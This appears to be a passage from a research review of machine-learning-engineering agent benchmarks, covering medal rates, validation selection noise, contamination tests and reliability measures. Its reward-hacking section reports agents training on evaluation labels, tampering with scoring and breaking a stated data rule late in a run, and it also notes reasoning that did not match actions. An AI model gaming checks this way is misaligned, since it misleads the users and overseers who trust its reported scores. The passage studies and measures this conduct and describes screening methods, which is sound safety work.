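
Because of such differences, *Praxist* (2026) ran every agent in its comparison on the same pool of hardware and did not list the results beside the public leaderboard.

Extra time may help agents more now than it did in 2024. Pro² Agent won 53 medals with 24 hours and 57 with 48, though one run at each limit is weak evidence. Although it won the most medals, it won gold in 25% of competitions with the longer limit, compared with 35% for MLEvolve. Its lead comes from winning more silver and bronze medals.

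Scores on Lite are higher because its competitions are easier, so they aren't comparable to full-set scores. AIBuildAI, for example, has a medal rate of 63.1% on the full set and 77.3% on Lite. The next table covers only the 22 Lite competitions.

| Agent | Language model | Medal rate on Lite |
|---|---|---|
| AIDE (2024) | o1-preview | 34.3% |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 68.2% |
| Famou-Agent 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.8% |
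| AIBuildAI | Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% |
| Famou-Agent 2.0 | Gemini 3 Pro | 80.3% |
| AiScientist | Gemini 3 Flash | 81.8% |
| AiScientist | GLM-5 | 81.8% |

The results for AiScientist, Codex and AIBuildAI come from *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026), and those for Famou-Agent 2.0 from *Why Solve It Twice?* (2026). Each competition on Lite is worth 4.5 points, so the best few agents are practically tied.

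Some other Lite scores measure something different. *Why Solve It Twice?* reports that the HASTE system scored 77.3% after several phases of accumulating skills and 40.9% in a single pass from a cold start. *EurekAgent* (2026) reports 85.7%, or six medals in seven selected competitions, with one run each. In *Evolutionary Ensemble Search* (2026), the developers saw the grades between rounds of work and counted the best recorded result for each task. They acknowledge that this does not estimate how often a finished agent would succeed on its first attempt.

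### How much comes from the models

Since language models and scaffolds improved together, the best evidence comes from comparisons that hold one of them fixed.

Scaffolds that use the same model still differ considerably in performance. Three agents used Gemini 3 Pro for 24 hours on the full set of competitions. Kapso won medals in 50.7% of them, MARS in 56.0% and Famou-Agent 2.0 in 64.4%. Their hardware differed, but the 14-point gap between Kapso and Famou-Agent 2.0 is probably too large for hardware or chance to explain fully.

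Tests of AiScientist suggest that a good scaffold helps weaker models more. It beat the strongest comparable agent by 4.5 points with Gemini 3 Flash and by 16.7 with GLM-5, reaching 81.8% with each model. On the full set, Pro² Agent matched AIBuildAI-2 at 24 hours even though it used the lightweight Gemini 3.5 Flash to write and review its code, with the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro supervising.

Pro² Agent also underwent the most closely controlled test of a scaffold. Before writing its first full solution, it lists problems that might limit performance, such as running out of memory, and searches the web and research papers for remedies. It then tests one remedy at a time. The researchers compared it on Lite with two simpler agents that used the same models and tools. After five working programs, a plain coding loop had a medal rate of 30.3%, a version that searched for methods first had 36.4%,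 and Pro² Agent had 66.7%. These figures measure how quickly each agent found a good solution, and the gap may shrink over a full 24 hours.

Better models have also improved results substantially. Codex, a general-purpose coding agent, reached 68.2% on Lite with GPT-5.5, twice the 2024 result of a scaffold designed for these competitions. Not all of that gain comes from the model. Toledo's team had already raised AIDE with o1-preview to 45.9% on the same competitions by running it in a better computing environment.

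These results allow a rough breakdown of the roughly 48-point rise on Lite, from 34.3% to 81.8%. About 12 points could come from the computing environment, 22 from newer models and general-purpose coding agents, and 14 from specialised scaffolds. The figures come from different papers with different setups, so the split could easily be off by several points. A cleaner test, which none of these papers reports, would run the 2024 version of AIDE with a 2026 language model on all 75 competitions, using the original hardware and time limit.

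## Whether success carries over to new data and new tasks

Agents now win medals in most of MLE-bench's competitions, but each medal is a result on one test set for one old, public competition. These results could overstate how well an agent would do elsewhere, for two reasons. First, an agent submits the program that did best on its validation data, and that program may do worse on new rows from the same source. Second, the language model may have trained on a competition's winning solutions, or even on its data, so the agent may do worse on unfamiliar tasks. A separate test set reveals the first problem but not the second, because a remembered solution also does well on the test rows.

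### The luckiest of 500 programs

In the main MLE-bench runs, AIDE could write up to 500 scripts per competition, according to Chan and colleagues. Suppose all 500 have a true accuracy of 80%, and each script measures its accuracy on its own random sample of 400 validation rows. Chance alone would then give the scores a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 400} = 0.02$, or two percentage points. AIDE keeps the script with the highest score.

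Write the validation score of script $i$ as $v_i = \mu + \sigma z_i$, where $\mu$ is the true accuracy, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, and the $z_i$ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The winner's score is $\mu + \sigma \max_i z_i$. The chance that all $n$ draws fall below a value $t$ is $\Phi(t)^n$, where $\Phi(t)$ is the area under the bell curve $\varphi$ to the left of $t$. Solving $\Phi(t)^{500} = \tfrac{1}{2}$ gives $t = 2.99$, so about half the time the winner's luck is worth three standard deviations or more. The average is

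$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i z_i\big] = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} t\, n\, \Phi(t)^{n-1} \varphi(t)\, dt \approx 3.04 \quad \text{for } n = 500.$$

The winning script therefore appears to be 86% accurate, and on new data it will be right about 80% of the time. The error grows slowly with the number of scripts:

| Scripts | Average overstatement, in standard deviations | Winner's apparent accuracy |
|---|---|---|
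| 1 | 0 | 80.0% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 83.1% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 85.0% |
| 500 | 3.0 | 86.1% |
| 5,000 | 3.7 | 87.4% |

(AIDE's limit was 5,000 scripts in the 100-hour runs.)

The agent loses nothing here by choosing the luckiest script, since the others are no better. The choice matters when scripts differ in quality. Suppose their true accuracies also vary around 80%, with a standard deviation of two points. The chosen script will then score about 88.6%, but half of its lead over the average is luck, so its true accuracy is about 84.3%. The agent has missed the best of the 500 scripts, which has a true accuracy of about 86.1%.

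If all scripts are scored on the same validation rows, they share much of the noise in their scores. An easy set of rows, for example, raises every score without changing the ranking. If three-quarters of the noise variance is shared, the average overstatement in the best score among 500 equally good scripts falls from 3.0 standard deviations to 1.5.

### What selection costs real agents

Toledo and colleagues measured this loss on MLE-bench Lite. Their agents scored each script by five-fold cross-validation, which is less noisy than a single split. In one experiment, the agents searched as usual, but the researchers picked the final script by its test score. In another, test scores guided the search as well. Real agents don't have access to test scores, so these experiments only show how much performance is lost by relying on imperfect validation scores.

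Picking the final script by its test score raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points, depending on the agent. Using test scores throughout gave these gains:

| Agent | Gain in medal rate from using test scores throughout |
|---|---|
| AIRA with MCTS | 9.4 points |
| AIRA with evolution | 12.4 points |
| AIRA with greedy search | 15.0 points |
| AIDE with greedy search | 16.6 points |

Choosing the best script at the end recovered the entire loss for MCTS and evolution, and more than 60% of it for the greedy agents. The agents had mostly found good scripts but submitted others. AIDE's progress over 24 hours is consistent with this, since its validation scores kept improving while its medal rate on test data levelled off and fell slightly.

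These gains are an upper limit on what better selection could achieve, because picking the highest of many test scores favours scripts that got lucky on the test rows, just as picking by validation score favours luck on the validation rows. The effect could be substantial on MLE-bench's smallest test sets. Toledo's team tried to improve selection by taking the three scripts with the best validation scores and counting the best test score among them. This added about 10 points to the medal rate, but that gain is also an upper limit, and an agent with only one submission would still have to guess which of the three to send.

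### Scoring every script on the same hidden rows

In AIRA2, Hambardzumyan and colleagues changed how the agent's scripts are scored. The scaffold splits the labelled data once, at random. The agent trains on 80%. The scaffold scores every script on another 10%, whose labels the agent never sees, and these scores guide the search. The scaffold uses the last 10% only at the end, to choose which script to submit.

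On 30 MLE-bench competitions, this raised the agent's average percentile rank among human entrants by 13.0 points after 24 hours and by 18.4 after 72. The gains calculated from the averages in the main results table are slightly larger, at 15.0 and 19.7 points. Without the hidden rows, the agent did no better after 72 hours than after 24. The gain came even though the final model never trains on a fifth of the data.

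Hambardzumyan's team then examined why long searches had gone wrong before. If the search had overfitted to the 10% of rows that guided it, choosing the final script on those rows would have worked clearly worse than choosing on the untouched rows. The difference was marginal, and test results kept improving either way. The team concludes that the earlier decline came from noisy and inconsistent scoring, not from overfitting to a particular set of rows. This agrees with the calculation above, in which each script picks its own validation rows and so each score has its own random error.

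The experiment doesn't show how much of the noise was luck. The older arrangement also let agents report their own scores, and some of their evaluation code had bugs. One bug gave a perfect validation score on any split, so no correctly scored script could then take the lead. Hidden external scoring removes both problems at once. It still lost about four percentile points compared with choosing by test score. Hambardzumyan and colleagues warn that true overfitting may return when agents search with more computing power.

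A script can also leak information from the validation data into training, even when the rows are consistent. In the house-price table, a column with the average price in each neighbourhood would leak if the script computed it from the whole table, because each validation house's price would be included in its neighbourhood's average. *ScienceFlow* describes an agent, MLE-STAR, that checks its code for such leaks.

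### Old datasets and recent competitions

All of this concerns new rows for a task the agent has already worked on. The early evidence on new tasks looked bad. In MLAgentBench, agents had 100% success on some older datasets but 0% on recent Kaggle competitions. Huang and colleagues point out that these competitions may have appeared after the language models' training. Contamination, meaning the presence of a test's tasks, answers or winning solutions in the training data, would explain that pattern.

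Difficulty could also explain much of the difference in results between older and newer tasks. Older datasets tend to be small and clean, and standard libraries handle them well, whereas a recent competition may involve unusual data formats or long training runs. The starting programs supplied with the older datasets may also have been easier to improve. Separating the effect of difficulty from that of familiarity would require testing agents on old and new tasks of equal difficulty, or on the same task in a familiar and an unfamiliar form.

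### What MLE-bench's tests could detect

Chan and colleagues tried the second approach, along with a test of whether GPT-4o did better in competitions it knew well. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and it usually gives higher probabilities to text from its training data. The researchers defined its familiarity with a document of $T$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_T$ as the average of these probabilities:

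$$F = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p\big(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}\big).$$

For each competition, they averaged $F$ over the main page and the five most popular discussion posts, where winners typically describe their methods. They found no correlation between familiarity and GPT-4o's score in AIDE.

This test can detect an advantage that grows with familiarity, but it would miss one that is about the same for every competition, which is possible because all 75 are public and most are years old. If popular competitions are both more familiar and harder, the two effects could cancel out. A high $F$ may also mean only that a post uses predictable language.

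For the other test, the researchers rewrote all 75 descriptions by hand, removing the competition's name, every reference to Kaggle and any text the agent didn't need. GPT-4o's medal rate was 8.5% with the original descriptions and 8.4% with the rewritten ones. This is good evidence that the agent didn't depend on recognising a competition by name. But the standard errors were 0.6 and 1.0 points, so the results are compatible with a true difference of about two points in either direction, roughly a quarter of the agent's medal rate. The competition data and the problem also stayed the same, and either could have led the agent to recall a known solution.

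A plagiarism detector compared the medal-winning code with up to 50 public notebooks per competition and found no copying. The detector would miss a borrowed strategy, such as using the type of network that won. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that subtler contamination remains possible and that their results may not hold for later models. They also had to drop Gemini 1.5 Pro from the comparison because its provider's filter kept blocking its output as recitation. Such filters make mistakes, but the blocked output is at least weak evidence that some models were reproducing existing text.

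In one early experiment, researchers gave GPT-4's base model the first few rows of Kaggle's Titanic dataset, a passenger list used to predict who survived. The model reproduced the next several rows exactly, so it must have memorised them from its training data. The experiment doesn't show that memorisation raised any score on MLE-bench, where the rules forbid a language model from writing predictions from its own knowledge.

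### Tables that language models know by heart

*Elephants Never Forget* (Bordt, Nori and colleagues, 2024) tested more systematically whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had memorised tables. In each of four tests, the models received part of a data file and had to reproduce what was missing exactly. They had to continue the file's opening rows, complete a row from a random place in the file, fill in one highly distinctive value, or produce the first token of the next row.

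Both models could continue the opening rows of all six popular datasets tested, including Titanic and Iris, a table of flower measurements. GPT-4 could reproduce Iris and a wine dataset in full. For Adult, a census table of incomes, and a dataset of California house prices, the tests extracted only the opening rows, which often appear in published notebooks. Reproducing a table is close to conclusive evidence of memorisation, because no model could guess long runs of random measurements. Failing to reproduce one is only weak evidence against memorisation, since a model may have memorised a table that these prompts fail to extract.

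The researchers next checked whether memorisation affected predictions. They gave the models 20 labelled rows and asked them to predict the label of another row, with the data in four formats. The "altered" format changes digits that hardly affect the answer and disguises names and identifiers. The "reworded" format also renames the columns and rounds the numbers. The last format removes all meaning by rescaling the numbers and naming the columns X1, X2 and so on. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy in percent.

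| Dataset | Original | Altered | Reworded | Without meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic (memorised) | 96 | 82 | 80 | 65 |
| Wine (memorised) | 96 | 95 | 87 | 90 |
| Iris (memorised) | 99 | 95 | 95 | 92 |
| Diabetes (memorised) | 74 | 73 | 73 | 62 |
| Adult (opening rows memorised) | 81 | 81 | 79 | 63 |
| Income survey of 2022 (new) | 78 | 78 | 77 | 57 |
| Hospital care (new) | 69 | 71 | 71 | 55 |
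| Travel survey of 2022 (new) | 62 | 62 | 65 | 48 |

On the five older datasets, accuracy fell by an average of six points between the original and reworded formats. Titanic accounted for half of that drop. On the three new datasets, average accuracy didn't fall. This comparison is more informative than MLAgentBench's because the problem stays almost the same while its appearance changes. It also shows that GPT-4 used real knowledge on the new datasets, since its accuracy on them dropped sharply only when the columns lost their meaning.

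The result was even clearer for share prices, where GPT-4 had to predict the next day's NASDAQ index from the previous 20 days. Its typical error was 0.07% for 2020, before its training data ended, and 1.30% for 2022, slightly worse than the 1.20% from repeating the previous day's value.

In these experiments the language model makes the predictions itself, so remembering a label helps it directly. Remembered labels don't directly help an agent that trains a separate model, although the agent may still remember which features or settings worked. Bordt's results therefore matter most for studies that test on small public tables, and they support including newer datasets as a precaution, as CAAFE's developers did.

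### Tasks invented for the purpose

Testing models on a new problem avoids most of this uncertainty. In 2024 Håvard Tveit Ihle invented a dataset in which each example is a list of 512 points on a plane. Some of the points trace a circle, square, triangle, pentagon or star, and the rest are noise. Each language model received 1,000 labelled examples and had five chances to write a program that recognises the shape. When the shapes varied in size, position and angle, neither GPT-4o nor Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat guessing on test data, and Gemini Advanced produced no valid result.

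Ihle then fixed the size, position and angle. GPT-4o reached almost 80%, with a network that treated neighbours in the list as neighbours on the plane, although the points came in random order. Sorting them from left to right raised the accuracy of the same program to about 90%. Claude's first program reached about 95%, but it used test accuracy to decide which version of its model to keep, so Ihle disqualified it. (Training reached about 95% without that choice.)

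Claude's next attempt used proper validation data, but rotated every point by a different random angle in both the training and validation examples. Accuracy was 84.5% on validation data and 22.2% on test data, where guessing gives 20%. Claude attributed the gap to memorisation of the training examples, but memorisation would have lowered the validation score too. The gap arose because the validation data no longer resembled the test data, so a larger validation set would not have closed it. The evaluation used only one conversation per model, so its results are more useful as examples than as measurements.

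Ihle turned the idea into a benchmark, WeirdML. Its first version had six tasks, and most models had at least 15 runs on each. *WeirdML Benchmark* gives these average accuracies in percent:

| Task | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1-preview | GPT-4o | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes, fixed position | 85 | 98 | 69 | 20 |
| Shapes, varying position | 29 | 32 | 23 | 20 |
| Reassembling pictures of clothes | 47 | 56 | 37 | 11 |
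| Reassembling varied photographs | 11 | 12 | 11 | 11 |
| Digits with only 26 labels | 80 | 36 | 30 | 10 |
| Winners of beginners' chess games | 53 | 59 | 47 | 50 |
| Average | 51 | 49 | 36 | |

No model did better than chance on the photographs. The training data include the correct position of every piece, so a program could rebuild each picture, flip or shift it, and cut it up again to get many more examples, but Ihle saw no model do this.

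WeirdML also has a selection effect, because a run's score is the best test accuracy among its five submissions, with feedback on test accuracy between them. The effect is small, since with 1,000 test examples and five equally good programs at 50% accuracy, the best score would be at most about two points too high on average.

Scores have since risen sharply. On the current set of 17 tasks, *Agentic WeirdML* reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 76.4% for Claude Opus 4.7 under the usual rules. They scored 88.3% and 87.9% when run as agents that could explore the training data and test their code before submitting. The average of the best scores by any model on each task is 92.3%. The agents set few new records and gained mainly by coming close to the best known result on almost every task. On four or five tasks, the agents trained a network in advance and pasted its weights into the submission as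 text, which avoided the two-minute limit on training. The rules allow this, and it probably made little difference to the averages.

*WeirdML Time Horizons* expresses progress as the estimated time a typical AI researcher would need for a task that a given model has a 50% chance of completing. This time rises from about 24 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. However, no person did the tasks, and other language models guessed the human times. Ihle's own guesses for three tasks were three to eight times lower, so the trend is more reliable than the absolute times.

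The shape tasks have been public since 2024, so newer models may have trained on them, and some other tasks reuse known pictures. But such a large rise on such unusual problems is hard to explain by memorization alone. The rise suggests that much of the improvement on Kaggle competitions reflects general skill.

### Time series and scientific data

Results from 2025 were much less encouraging for time series, which are measurements ordered in time, such as heart signals or daily sales. *TimeSeriesGym* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2025) contains 34 challenges from 23 sources. Some came from Kaggle, and others involved research code, such as translating an algorithm from one programming language to another. Given four hours and 50 steps per challenge, AIDE with GPT-4.1 made a valid submission in 57.3% of challenges and a reasonable one in 12.5%. For Kaggle tasks, "reasonable" meant better than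 the median entrant, and for the rest it meant a genuine attempt instead of invented output in the right format.

Other models did somewhat better on a subset of six challenges. OpenAI's o3 made valid submissions in 94.4% of attempts, against 66.7% for GPT-4.1, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest share of reasonable submissions, at 38.9%. With three times as many hours and steps, GPT-4.1's share of valid submissions fell slightly, but its share of reasonable ones rose from 28% to about 50%. These results are less clear than Cai and colleagues' conclusion that agents do not improve with more time. Each percentage comes from only 18 attempts.

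Unfamiliarity is probably not the main reason for the low scores. Cai's team repeated MLE-bench's familiarity measurement with GPT-4.1 and found no significant difference in familiarity between their own challenges and MLE-bench's. The agents had a sixth of the time MLE-bench allows, and AIDE, which writes one script at a time, struggled with repositories with many files. *LLM Agents Struggle at Time Series Machine Learning Engineering*, also from 2025, was equally pessimistic and added that existing benchmarks neglect practical skills such as preparing messy data.

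Newer agents have done better on related data, such as the machine and battery records described earlier. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) tested four agents on 20 scientific benchmarks, with tasks such as identifying molecules from mass spectra, and measured results on held-out data. All four beat the existing baselines on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 led with a mean gain of 10.4%. Three benchmarks accounted for 60% of its total gain, including one on electrical power flow, where its error fell by 64%. Its gains on the other 17 averaged about 5%.

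## What reliability means and how agents fail

An agent with a medal rate of 50% may win medals in the same half of the competitions in every run, so more runs would not add medals in the others. Or it may have a 50% chance of a medal in each competition, so a few more runs would win one in almost all of them. Only repeated runs on the same tasks can distinguish the two cases.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

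Researchers often summarise repeated runs as pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. For MLE-bench, Chan and colleagues estimated it from $n$ runs per competition, $c$ of which won a medal, and averaged over competitions:

$$\text{pass@}k = \underset{\text{competitions}}{\mathbb{E}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right].$$

The denominator is the number of ways to pick $k$ of the $n$ runs, and the numerator is the number of those picks that contain only failures. Suppose an agent succeeds in 3 of 16 runs on one task. Its pass@1 is its average success rate, 3/16, or 0.19. There are 12,870 ways to pick eight runs, and 1,287 of them contain only failures, so its pass@8 is 0.90.

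The agent benchmark τ-bench uses a stricter measure, pass^k, which is the chance that all $k$ attempts succeed. Its estimate is $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. The table compares the two measures for this agent and for a much better one that fails only once in 16 runs.

| Attempts | 3 of 16: at least one succeeds | 3 of 16: all succeed | 15 of 16: all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.94 |
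| 2 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.50 |

The zeros arise because there is no way to choose four successes from three. If the agent's true success rate is 3/16, its chance of eight successes in a row is about 1.5 in a million.

The right measure depends on the use. A company that builds one house-price model and has time to test several candidates can rely on pass@k. If an agent rebuilds the model every night and nobody checks the result, pass^k matters more, and even the agent that succeeds in 15 of 16 runs will probably fail at least once within two weeks.

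### Why eight attempts only doubled the medal rate

On MLE-bench, o1-preview with AIDE won medals in 16.9% of competitions with one attempt and 34.1% with eight. If every competition had been equally hard and the attempts independent, the figure for eight attempts would have been

$$1 - (1 - 0.169)^8 \approx 0.77.$$

The shortfall means the successes were concentrated in a minority of competitions. In the simplest model that fits both figures, the agent has the same chance $p$ of a medal in a share $s$ of the competitions and no chance in the rest. Solving $sp = 0.169$ and $s\,(1 - (1-p)^8) = 0.341$ gives $p \approx 0.49$ and $s \approx 0.34$. The agent would then have about an even chance of a medal in 26 of the 75 competitions and no chance in the other 49. The real chances must have varied more gradually, but in about two-thirds of competitions the agent would typically win no medal in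 eight attempts. GPT-4o shows the same pattern. Its medal rate rose from 8.7% to 17.0% with six attempts, but would have reached 42% if all the competitions had been equally difficult.

In *DeltaML-Bench*, Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney (2026) found a similar shortfall on 48 research repositories, where agents had to improve on a published result. With a search-based scaffold called ARG, GPT-5 succeeded in 33.9% of six-hour runs and solved 62.5% of the tasks at least once in four runs. If all the tasks had been equally difficult, it would have solved 81% of them at least once. With two twelve-hour runs per task, which take the same total time, the success rate per run rose to 49.0%, but the share of tasks solved at least once fell to 56.2%.

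Some newer agents are far more consistent. ScienceFlow medaled in an average of 70.2% of MLE-bench's 75 competitions over three runs, and in 54 of them at least once. Its average implies 158 medals out of a possible 162 in those 54 competitions, so it must have medaled in all three runs in at least 50 of them, which makes its pass^3 at least 50/75, or about 0.67.

### When a user can pick the winning attempt

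A high pass@k is useful only if the user can tell which attempt succeeded. On MLE-bench, the test score shows which one did, but a user has only validation scores. Toledo's team found that choosing by validation score often means choosing the wrong attempt.

Selection works much better when there is plenty of data to score on. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave agents a working XGBoost program that predicts whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late. The agents could train on 100,000 flights and evaluate on another 100,000, and the researchers scored the final programs on a million flights that no agent saw. They combined three agents with two open models and ran each pairing 52 times.

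The starting program had a ROC AUC of 0.7148. A single run typically raised this to 0.7412, the best of three runs to 0.7493, and the best of ten to 0.7548. The best run was the one with the highest evaluation score among those that followed the rules. Choosing by the hidden score would have given the same typical results, because the two scores ranked the runs almost identically. Extra runs also protected against a bad result. One run in 20 scored below 0.7220, but when the best of ten was chosen, one result in 20 fell below 0.7460.

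### How agents failed in 2024

Many agents in the original MLE-bench experiments failed before their models could be scored. The table shows the percentage of all attempts that produced a submission file and the percentage that produced a valid one.

| Language model and scaffold | Submitted a file | File was valid |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, AIDE | 98.4 | 82.8 |
| GPT-4o, AIDE | 70.7 | 54.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AIDE | 68.9 | 51.1 |
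| GPT-4o, ResearchAgent | 65.6 | 44.3 |
| GPT-4o, OpenHands | 59.1 | 52.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, AIDE | 46.3 | 27.3 |

Chan and colleagues found from the logs that the agents did not always use a tool that checked a file's format and explained any errors. They could use it as often as they liked, and their prompts encouraged them to, so format errors should have been easy to avoid.

ResearchAgent and OpenHands sometimes stopped within minutes, although their instructions were to improve the score for the full 24 hours. The researchers had even rewritten the description of ResearchAgent's tool for finishing a run to instruct the agent to exhaust every possible improvement first.

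Other runs ended by accident when a command filled the machine's memory or disk and crashed the process. ResearchAgent often opened files thousands of lines long, which left no room in its prompt for anything else. Agents neglected running time even though every prompt stated the time limit and the hardware, and the scaffolds kept reporting the time left.

The agents' most general weakness was recovering from mistakes. They did well when a well-known method worked at once, but had trouble finding the cause when it did not. In that year's *SUPER* tests of research code, agents likewise kept to their initial approach until it failed.

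### Errors that a score can hide

A crash is easy to notice, but other mistakes leave a working program with a plausible score. Suppose the house-price table covers ten years of sales and the agent shuffles the rows before splitting them. The model then learns from some of the final year's sales and predicts others from the same year, so its validation score is a poor guide to how well it will predict next year's prices. Or suppose the company cares about percentage errors, but the script minimises squared errors in dollars. Training will then favour accuracy on expensive houses over accuracy on cheap ones.

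A separate test set exposes such a mistake only if it doesn't have the same fault. In the airline study, for example, the agents' instructions described one column as the scheduled departure time, but it held the actual departure time, which nobody knows in advance. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka disclose this and note that it affects all agents equally, but no score computed from these data could have revealed it. When they scored the same programs on flights from the following year, only a third of the improvement over the starting program remained.

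Examining each decision as well as the final score can catch silent errors. In *A Framework for Assessing AI Agent Decisions and Outcomes in AutoML Pipelines*, Du, Ahlawat and colleagues (2026) reviewed 23 agent-based AutoML systems, including SELA, AutoML-Agent and MLZero. All 23 relied mainly on final performance. None systematically measured the quality of decisions at each stage independently of the final result, and none tested how the finished model performed on noisy or changed data.

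Twenty of the systems had some check on intermediate steps, such as pass/fail tests, ablations or the scores that guide a search. These checks can miss a silent error or even reward it. For example, SELA's search would favour a feature that leaks the answer, because experiments that used it would get higher validation scores.

Du and colleagues propose a separate agent that reads the logs after a run and rates each decision. They tested it on 125 decisions, in 75 of which they had planted a fault, such as fitting an encoder on test data. It caught 68 of the faults and raised five false alarms, for an F1 score of 0.919. (F1 combines the share of faults caught with the share of alarms that are correct.)

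This result is less impressive for ordinary use, where faults are rarer. The evaluation agent wrongly flagged 10% of the sound decisions. If 50 of 1,000 decisions were faulty, it would catch about 45 of them and raise about 95 false alarms, so only about a third of its alarms would be correct. Planted faults may also be easier to spot than natural ones. In a separate test, the evaluation agent recognised only 6 of 12 cases in which an agent's stated reasoning did not match its actions.

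### Reward hacking

Some errors raise the score in a way the task-setter did not intend, which researchers call reward hacking. In machine-learning tasks, this usually means training on data reserved for evaluation, exploiting overlap between training and test data, submitting a model that someone else trained, or tampering with the scoring code. The term applies whether or not the agent intended to cheat.

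In 2024, Chan and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to screen the logs of all medal-winning runs on MLE-bench. It flagged 14.1% of o1-preview's submissions as possibly written by hand instead of predicted by a model, but human reviewers found every flag to be a false alarm. Confirmed cases appeared the following year, when METR found reward hacking in 7 of 164 attempts by OpenAI's o3 on one set of tasks. The rate can be much higher on a single task. In a small replication published by BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, o3 cheated in all ten runs of a task on speeding up model training.

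Studies published in 2026 measured the behaviour under different conditions. In the airline study, the instructions stated the rules for using the data, and the agent worked alone for one session. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten hours and one GPU to train a small language model to do well on a given benchmark, and forbade training on the benchmark's test data. Moukpe and colleagues audited the code and logs from their research repositories, comparing ARG with a simpler scaffold called Modular.

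Two other studies gave agents more opportunity to take shortcuts. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing the Public Score*, adapted 34 datasets, most of them from Kaggle, and left the labels of the evaluation file where the agents could read them. They then asked the agents, in user messages, for a higher score on that file for up to 30 rounds. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, planted shortcuts in artificial tables. In one task, rows from the same source, such as a device, appeared in both the training data and the public test data. An agent could look up the source's typical value instead of learning to predict, but this did not work on a hidden test with new sources.

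| Study | Agents | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka | Three agents with two open models | 3% (10 of 312) |
| Rank and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6, the most often flagged | 14% (12 flags in 84 runs) |
| Moukpe and colleagues | GPT-5 in Modular | 9% to 11% |
| Moukpe and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 in Modular | 33% to 48% |
| Moukpe and colleagues | Either model in ARG | None detected |
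| Chen and colleagues | 13 models | 30% (403 of 1,326) |
| Prasad and colleagues | Seven agents | 57% |

How often agents cheat varies too much between situations to give a single rate. The scaffold also seems to matter, but Moukpe and colleagues did not test which part of ARG made the difference. They also don't know how many cases their audit missed.

The 57% figure also depends on what counts as cheating. Looking up a device's typical value is sensible if future data will come from the same devices, and in half of the runs the instructions did not mention validity. However, when the instructions warned against such shortcuts, the rate fell only from 60% to 54%. Six of the seven agents also showed awareness of the problem in at least 88% of their runs that both automatic judges had classed as reward hacking.

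Warnings worked better in two other experiments. Explicitly banning exploitation of the evaluation labels cut its rate from 100% to 8.3% in one of Chen and colleagues' tests, and a threat of disqualification reduced o3's cheating from ten runs in ten to three. One possible reason is that a rule can specify label copying exactly, whereas a lookup by device resembles ordinary modelling. Warnings can also lose their effect during a long session. Rank and colleagues describe a run in which GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted after two and a half hours that it was not allowed to use a certain service to generate training data. It used the service after seven hours, when the rule was probably no longer in its prompt.

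More capable models often cheat more. Across the 13 models that Chen and colleagues tested, the rank correlation between capability and exploitation was as high as 0.77. On PostTrainBench, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score and the most flags for cheating. But Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with no flags, so strong performance does not require cheating.

### What screening changes

Reward hacking distorts the best results far more than the average. In the airline study, the ten runs that broke the rules included the seven highest-scoring of the 312. Removing those ten lowered the best ROC AUC from 0.8293 to 0.7695 but hardly changed the differences between the pairings' averages. A user who ran several attempts and kept the highest-scoring run without checking it would therefore probably pick one that broke the rules, if there was one.

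Li, Murtadha and colleagues (2026) screened the MLE-bench results of their system, Praxist, before reporting them in *From Experimental Artifacts to Solution Lineages*. They rejected 90,423 attempts, including some that merely built on a contaminated one. In nine competitions they replaced the best result with a clean one, which lowered the medal in four. Praxist still won medals in 60 of the 75 competitions, compared with 55 for Claude Code using Claude Opus 4.8. After the benchmark's own check for severe cheating, Claude Code had no score in five competitions. If it had won medals in all five, the two systems would have tied.

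Automatic screening can flag honest runs and miss dishonest ones. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka considered a rule that flags a run if its best evaluation score exceeds its hidden score by more than 0.03. On their data, the rule would have rejected two honest runs and missed two that had trained on the evaluation labels. They instead traced how each program used the labels and read every suspicious case themselves. NIST, the US standards agency, also had people confirm the cases that its transcript-review tool found, and warns that the tool may have missed others.

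Prevention is more reliable where it is possible. If a server holds the evaluation labels and returns only a score, as with AIRA2's hidden rows, an agent cannot train on the labels directly, although it can still overfit to the score. Hiding the labels does not stop an agent from exploiting a shortcut in the data themselves, which only a test on properly separated data will expose.

### What newer models have fixed

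Strong models now rarely fail to produce a usable result. In the main part of the airline study, all 312 runs ended with a program the researchers could score, although the agents started from working code. Weaker models still fail in this way on harder tasks. Many of Qwen3 Max's runs on PostTrainBench ended within three hours without a valid trained model.

Agents have also become better at recovering from mistakes. In one run that Rank and colleagues describe, Claude Opus 4.5 was training a small model to write code when the training command timed out. The agent cut the data from about 203,000 examples to 20,000 and trained again. It then traced an error to a missing configuration file, fixed it and used the remaining time for another round of training. The small model went from solving none of the test problems to solving 37%.

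The same run shows that planning around time limits is still a weakness. The agent checked the clock regularly, but it started a training job that needed almost 15 hours despite a ten-hour limit, and lost nearly six hours to it. Memory errors have become rarer, but they still ended 5% of Claude Opus 4.6's trials in Ferreira's tuning study.

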